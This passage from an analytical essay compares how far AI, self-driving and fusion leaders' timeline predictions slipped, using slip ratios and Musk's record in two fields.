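One reason is that AI companies can try again quickly, since they release new models every few months and learn from each one. Commonwealth Fusion has to install 18 magnets, each weighing about 20 tons, before it can run SPARC once, and a mistake in the design of a fusion machine can take years to find and fix.

Self-driving cars have a different problem, which Musk explained in 2017. He said you still won't be comfortable falling asleep in a car that crashes once in a thousand trips. Suppose a prototype needs help on one trip in 10 and engineers cut the failure rate tenfold every 18 months. After three years it needs help on one trip in 1,000, which is enough for an impressive demonstration. Reaching one in 100,000 takes another three years, and passengers would hardly notice the improvement on an ordinary trip.

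Tesla's robotaxis may still crash more often than human drivers. In January 2026 the news site Electrek estimated that they crashed about once every 55,000 miles. Human drivers crash about once every 200,000 miles, counting unreported crashes. The comparison is rough because the fleet was small and the figure for human drivers depends on guesses about unreported crashes.

AI leaders' forecasts have most resembled those about self-driving cars when the product had to work nearly every time without anyone checking it. Altman's and Suleyman's forecasts about hallucinations failed, and Suleyman's forecast of tireless agents is on course to fail too. AI can be less reliable and still be useful in programming and mathematics, because a programmer can review code before using it and a mathematician needs only one correct proof from a thousand attempts.

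### Musk in both fields

Musk has made predictions in both fields, so his claims can help separate the effect of the speaker from that of the technology. His predictions would slip about as much as those of other leaders in the same field if delays depended only on the technology, and about equally in both fields if they depended only on the speaker. The table gives the median slip ratio of the misses in each group.

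| Speaker | Self-driving | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | At least 4.5 (3 claims) | At least 2.1 (4 claims) |
| Other leaders | At least 1.8 (3 claims) | At least 1.4 (5 claims) |

Both the speaker and the field seem to matter. Musk's median is about 2.5 times as high as other leaders' in self-driving and 1.5 times as high in AI. His median is roughly twice as high in self-driving as in AI, while the other leaders' is only about 30 percent higher. If these figures are taken at face value, the speaker makes slightly more difference than the field.

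Much of the gap between Musk's two medians, however, comes from the age of the claims, because the minimum ratio of an unfulfilled claim keeps rising. His best-known failed forecast in AI, that it would be smarter than any single human, is now almost 33 months old and has a ratio of at least 1.5. His best-known failure in self-driving, the robotaxi claim, had a ratio of about 1.6 (33 ÷ 20.3) at the same age, in January 2022. Nobody can tell yet whether the AI claim will also reach 4.5.

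Musk's short-range predictions have been similarly accurate in both fields. In June 2025 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's house by the 28th, and one did. In January 2026 he said that production of the Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel, would start in April, and it did, though very slowly. Similarly, xAI released Grok 4.6 when he had said it would. His dates are fairly good when the work is nearly finished, but poor when it still depends on something nobody has done before.

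The fusion companies, Zimmer and Waymo were also late, so Musk's record doesn't account for all of the missed dates. The other AI executives did better, with six hits and five misses among their settled claims. But the AI table includes every gradable launch promise for which a dated source was found, while the claims about cars and fusion are a short selection of well-known ones. A full list of Waymo's announcements would surely include some promises that it kept.

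### Months in one field, years in another

Two forecasts with the same slip ratio can be late by very different amounts of time. Amodei's one-year forecast for SWE-bench came true five months late, a ratio of 1.4. The same ratio on SPARC's original 63-month schedule would be a delay of 25 months. An employer can wait five months for a better programming tool without changing many plans, but a utility that expected electricity from a new plant would have to find another supply for two years.

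The AI claims also cover much shorter periods, most of them less than two years, while Lockheed Martin's and Commonwealth Fusion's covered about five. Longer forecasts leave more time for unforeseen problems, so the fairest comparison would use AI claims that cover similar periods.

Of the AI claims with a verdict, only Altman's 2021 claim about legal documents and medical advice and OpenAI's claim about significant discoveries allowed three years or more. Both came true early, the opposite of what happened in fusion, but both were loosely worded and neither required anyone to build a physical machine. Musk's 2020 forecast that AI would be vastly smarter than people within five years, which the totals exclude, allowed as much time as Lockheed Martin's fusion forecast and also failed.

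Better comparisons will be possible within a few years. OpenAI's automated researcher is due in March 2028, and Altman has forecast AGI by January 2029. Like the claims about robotaxis and fusion, both predictions were made more than two years ahead and described something that did not yet exist.
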